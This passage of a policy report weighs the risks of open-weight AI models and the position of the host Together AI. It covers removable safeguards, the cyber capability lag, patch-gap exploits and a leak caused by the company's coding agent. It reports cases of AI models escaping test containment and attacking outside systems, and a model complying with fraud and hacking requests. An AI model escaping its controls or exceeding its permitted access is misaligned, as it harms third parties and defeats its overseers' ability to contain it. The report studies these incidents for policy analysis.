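4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. The researchers knew of no case in which attackers had successfully used an open model for this purpose. A closed developer can monitor its users, but it would struggle to tell an attacker from a legitimate security tester.
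5. Consider how easily defenders can adapt. They can use the same models to find and fix holes first.
6. State the uncertainties. The analysis holds only if defenders keep their better access to the best tools and invest in using them.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low, but they concluded the opposite about fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but open image models made them much easier for non-experts to produce. Users could fine-tune a model to depict a specific person, and some models could run on a phone. The images had already harmed people.

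Their finding about vulnerabilities applies to the models of early 2024. Z.ai reports on its *GLM-5.3* page that the model's hacking ability developed faster than the company expected, and that its results on tests of exploiting security holes were more than double its predecessor's. High test scores do not prove that attackers are using the model, but anyone relying on the 2024 conclusion would now have to repeat at least the last three steps.

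The researchers also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and judged six of them incomplete, but noted that this did not make those studies wrong. They acknowledged that their framework gives no way to weigh benefits against risks and does not cover unforeseen dangers. They did not analyze scenarios in which AI takes over.

A month later, Liang and 20 others submitted much the same argument to NTIA (Stanford HAI, *Request for Comment on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). Sixteen of the 21 had also co-written the paper. The signatories signed in a personal capacity and stated that their recommendations did not necessarily reflect the views of their organizations, so this was not a Together AI filing, even though a co-founder signed it.

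The signatories asked the government to fund research on marginal risk and to base any substantial requirements for developers on strong evidence. They warned that holding developers liable for what other people do with their models could discourage open releases. This advice would suit Together AI, but the signatories also suggested that the best place to prevent harm may be downstream of the weights, for example through better tracing of how people use models. Kapoor and colleagues had named Together AI as an example of a host that knows which models its customers run, and thought developers might be able to work with such hosts to monitor use. A government that followed this advice could leave developers free to publish weights while giving companies like Together AI new duties.

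## The objections and the evidence on them

Critics of open weights write about the developers who publish them, Chinese models, or the July 2026 letter. No critic is known to have addressed Together AI by name, but their objections still apply to the company, which signed the letter and makes much of its money from open-weight models.

### Safeguards and recall

People on both sides accept that nobody can recall published weights and that users can often remove a model's safeguards. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) wants American developers to publish more open models but concedes both points.

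Some Chinese models have few guardrails to remove. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department, asked one DeepSeek model for help with hacking and online scams, including hijacking webcams and running romance frauds. The model complied every time, while comparable American models refused nearly every request, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*.

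CAISI and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) later tested Kimi K3 together. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model helped develop exploits, or working attacks on software flaws, and that its safeguards did not prevent this. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was a few months behind the best closed models in ability but much further behind in safety.

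These results cover safeguards as the developers shipped them. They don't show how long a well-made safeguard would last against someone who has the weights and wants to remove it. Hedlin hopes American researchers can delete dangerous abilities from open models and build guardrails that users cannot easily remove. To encourage this, the government would promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models met set standards for performance and safety, and would pay only once they delivered the models. The plan is not evidence that such safeguards already exist.

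Closed models have had serious failures of a different kind. During a test in 2026, an OpenAI model got past the controls meant to contain it and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Anthropic then reported that its models had reached the open internet and attacked the security systems of three organizations. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, neither company found out until days or weeks later.

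Keeping weights private therefore does not guarantee control, but it does let someone switch the model off. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) recounts that the Commerce Department once forced Anthropic to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, completely offline. No official could take every copy of Kimi K3 offline. For customers who had built products on Anthropic's two models, the episode is an argument for open weights.

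The Hugging Face attack also produced the best evidence for the letter's claim that defenders need open models. Hugging Face first asked a closed American model to analyze data from the intrusion, but the model refused because its safeguards treated the request as attempted hacking. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and used it to respond to the attack. This is a single case, and a closed developer could prevent a repeat by giving vetted security teams a version that refuses less. GLM-5.2 was useful partly because it did not refuse, and an attacker would benefit from that too.

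### How much risk release adds

One way to judge the marginal risk of a new open model is to look at how far open models lag behind closed ones in capability. Three recent estimates of this lag range from about three to seven months.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open models with closed ones released earlier. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* made a similar comparison for the research group Epoch AI, using the group's index of cybersecurity ability. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counted the days open models took to match overall benchmark scores that closed models had already achieved.

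| Estimate | Date | What it covers | Open model | Lag |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Overall ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Overall ability | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

Much of the difference probably comes from which skills were tested. Kimi K3 came close to the best closed models on general benchmarks in July, but the British and American testers found it well behind those models at attacking software. One of their tests used 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, and measured how far each model got toward a working exploit. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, while Kimi K3 could not complete the hardest levels. It still did better than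 GLM-5.2, one of the models AISI used for its July estimate.

The two cybersecurity estimates overlap and come from different tests of different models, so they do not show that the lag grew between July and October. AISI did find that the lag changed within its own tests, where it had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

A ban on Chinese models might force Together AI's customers to switch from Kimi, which is Chinese, to Ergo, which is American. On Raschka's figures, they would then be about six months behind the best closed models instead of about three.

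A lag gives defenders time to find and fix flaws in their own software with a new closed model before attackers can download an open model that finds the same flaws. Six months may be plenty for a web browser that updates itself, but it is short for a hospital or factory with old equipment that hasn't been updated in years. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's warning that defenders now have less time to prepare, and adds that open models are much cheaper to run.

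Open models' lag behind the best models offers little protection against one kind of attack. Firefox's makers publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, so an attacker can read the fix and work out which flaw it corrects. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. A victim would only have had to click once. An open model that is months behind the best is therefore already good enough to produce an exploit before users receive the update. Skilled attackers have long done this by hand, so the marginal risk is that open models make it faster and cheaper, and that no developer can cut the attacker off. Software makers can reduce this risk by shipping updates sooner after they publish the fixes.

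Lee's demonstration does not show that criminals are doing the same. Evidence from real attacks is harder to interpret. In October 2026, companies disclosed so many critical flaws that some people called the month "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) described this as the point when the cyber risks of AI began to materialize. But a list of flaws does not show whether people found them with open or closed models, or how many of them defenders found.

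Kapoor and colleagues judged in 2024 that open models added little risk in this area, provided defenders kept their access to better tools. Defenders who can use the best closed models still have better tools, but AISI's figures suggest their lead has shrunk.

### Tests before access

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to the July letter within days in a post summarized in Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed with the signatories that open weights can help competition and customer control. He rejected their claims that openness necessarily makes AI safer and gives defenders an advantage. He also wrote that a ban on Chinese models would miss the real threat because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses."

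Amodei asked instead for tighter controls on chip exports, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The letter's signatories oppose "premature restrictions" and prefer protections tied to demonstrated harms. They could accept a test that only produced information, but would find it harder to accept one that kept a failing model off the market, because officials would then be acting on expected rather than demonstrated harm.

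*Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes this kind of condition. Testers would check whether each highly capable model could hack, help with biological weapons or escape human control. Models that passed could enter the American market, and officials could withdraw them if further tests exposed a flaw. China already requires developers, including foreign ones, to show that a model meets its content rules before offering it to the public.

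There is enough time for a first check, at least. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16 and published the weights on July 27. CAISI once tested another Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, within a week of its release, although the Commerce Department held back the results for months. But an American condition on market access would not stop Moonshot from publishing a model, and would mainly affect American companies that use or host it.

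*Test, Standardize, Restrict*, written by a former State Department official who led its AI diplomacy, proposes that the government develop standards with industry and apply them first to cloud providers, makers of coding tools and other companies that offer models to customers. The standards would be voluntary at first. Federal agencies could then write them into contracts, and the Commerce Department could eventually use test results to justify barring American companies from hosting particular models. Regular testing would cost about $60 million a year.

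The official writes that, on the evidence so far, no Chinese model would come close to passing. A strict version of this plan could therefore remove most of Together AI's catalog, even though it would apply the same standard to every country's models. A looser version might require only that hosts test a model and publish the results. Few large hosts do so now. Microsoft is the only major provider to have said publicly that it specifically tested a Chinese model, and its documentation now leaves customers to evaluate the models that Microsoft does not sell directly.

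### What a host could enforce

Unlike the publisher of a download, a host can refuse or suspend a customer, screen requests with a separate filter, and take a model down for all its customers at once. These powers matter most for the largest models. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3 would fill 1.4 terabytes, so most people who want to use it will go through a host.

The same powers don't apply to a criminal group or foreign government that has its own hardware, or to anyone content with a smaller model. Rules for hosts would make misuse less convenient without preventing it, much as Amodei implied in his remark about legitimate businesses.

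Enforcement also conflicts with privacy. A host can easily tell which model a customer is running, but it has to examine the prompts to learn what the customer is using the model for. An automatic filter can check each prompt and then discard it, but the host has to keep records to spot someone who spreads an attack over hundreds of harmless-looking requests. A usage policy that forbids hacking or fraud does little if the host can't detect violations, and many of Together AI's customers want a host that keeps as little data as possible.

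Hosts may also have obligations to developers. Kimi K3's license requires any company that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $20 million to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Together AI's revenue is about 60 times that threshold. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* points out that customers might never see the terms of such an agreement. An agreement of this kind would make it harder to argue that a host of open weights is independent of the developer.

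### The leak of customer prompts

On November 21, 2026, Together AI disclosed that prompts had leaked from its shared service. The company promotes open models partly as a way to protect customers' data.

One of Together AI's own coding agents caused the leak by mistake, according to *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026). The company had collected samples of prompts for software testing and stored them in a private online repository. While working on a separate, public project, the agent published a credential that gave access to that repository. Automated scanning caught the error and the company reversed it, but an intruder had already used the credential to copy the samples.

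The prompts came from requests to MiniMax M3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6, mostly on June 24 and July 4, 8 and 14. The intruder searched them for passwords and keys to other services and tried the ones they found. Faisal doesn't say how many customers were affected, and in late November the company was still checking whether the prompts contained personal information. The company said it had no reason to believe the data had spread further and understood that the samples had since been deleted.

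Prakash apologized. The company restricted its credentials, began checking all proposed code changes for secrets, and changed its rules for coding agents. It also made "zero data retention", a setting under which it does not store prompts, the default for new accounts. That should limit future leaks but will also leave less evidence for anyone trying to detect misuse.

Five of the keys the intruder tried were decoys from the security firm Dragos. Between July and November, Dragos had sent AI services about two million prompts containing unique links and fake credentials and waited to see who used them (Moore, 2026, *Three breaches, endless leaks*). The experiment showed that attackers had broken into three hosts, none of which had noticed. Some of the stolen requests carried a zero-data-retention flag (The Hacker News, 2026, *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of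 Prompt Theft*).

OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many hosts, dropped three of them after the research. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) does not name the three. It links to notices from Together AI and two other hosts, but this does not mean that OpenRouter dropped Together AI. Fireworks AI, a competitor of Together AI, had two breaches of its own in October. Hackers stole billing information and customer data, according to Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026).

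Another of Dragos's findings is more awkward for the sales pitch for American hosting. An unnamed Chinese lab opened the secret links in more than half of the decoy prompts sent to its models. It also opened links in prompts that Dragos had sent to American hosts selling the same models, so those prompts had reached the lab. One host, Novita, confirmed that it had forwarded some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax. No known evidence connects Together AI to this practice, but a customer cannot easily tell whether a host runs the weights on its own machines or forwards the prompts.

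None of this affects companies that run open weights on their own hardware. Customers of a host can only choose one they trust and leave if it proves untrustworthy.

### Self-interest on both sides

When Anthropic did not sign the July letter, David Sacks and other critics accused it of using safety to protect its business. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American labs from competition but said "that has never been my goal." *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* casts doubt on this and describes Anthropic's proposals on distillation as an indirect way to eliminate its main open competitors.

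The same suspicion can apply to Together AI, since both sides have money at stake. That does not settle who is right, but it helps to look at what each has said or done against its own interest.

Amodei opposed a ban that would have helped Anthropic. The mandatory tests he supports would apply to Anthropic too, although open developers would probably find them harder to pass. A closed developer whose model fails can add filters on its servers and retake the test, while an open developer has to build the protection into weights that users can change.

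Together AI published RedPajama, which its competitors were free to use, and has advised customers to send some of their hardest work to OpenAI. Both cost it something, though it also benefits from more open models because it hosts them. It has taken no known policy position that would reduce its revenue. OpenAI and Google are more persuasive signatories in this respect because they make most of their money from closed models, although both also publish open ones.

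### Whether weights are enough for research

James Landay, a director of Stanford HAI, sympathizes with the July letter but thinks its signatories ask for too little. In August 2026 he told the institute's news site that releasing only the weights is "open distribution" rather than an open model, because people can run the model but cannot see what it learned from or why it behaves as it does.

Landay wants developers to release the code, the tools, and either the training data or a description of it detailed enough for outsiders to audit. He argues that without these, researchers cannot study how training data shapes a model's cultural assumptions or check how fairly it represents different groups.

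The security firm CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security holes when the prompt touched on subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. Outsiders could discover this pattern by testing the model, but they would need to see how DeepSeek made it to find out whether the pattern came from deliberate training or an accident in the data.

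Plenty of scientific work doesn't need that. A chemist who uses a model to search the literature mainly needs it to be good, affordable and unchanged from year to year, and open weights help with the last two. Researchers who study how models compute their answers can also do a lot with weights alone. Landay's objection applies most to researchers who want to explain where a model's behavior came from or to build a better model.

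Together AI's experience with RedPajama supports him. If gaps in Meta's description of its data did hold back the team's larger model, even the documented account that Landay proposes as an alternative would have to be much more detailed than Meta's description.

Landay says almost no lab, American or Chinese, meets his standard. That standard would rule out nearly everything Together AI offered to scientists when it joined the Genesis Mission. The July letter's signatories ask for investment in shared datasets, but none of their main requests would have developers publish the data behind the models they have already released.
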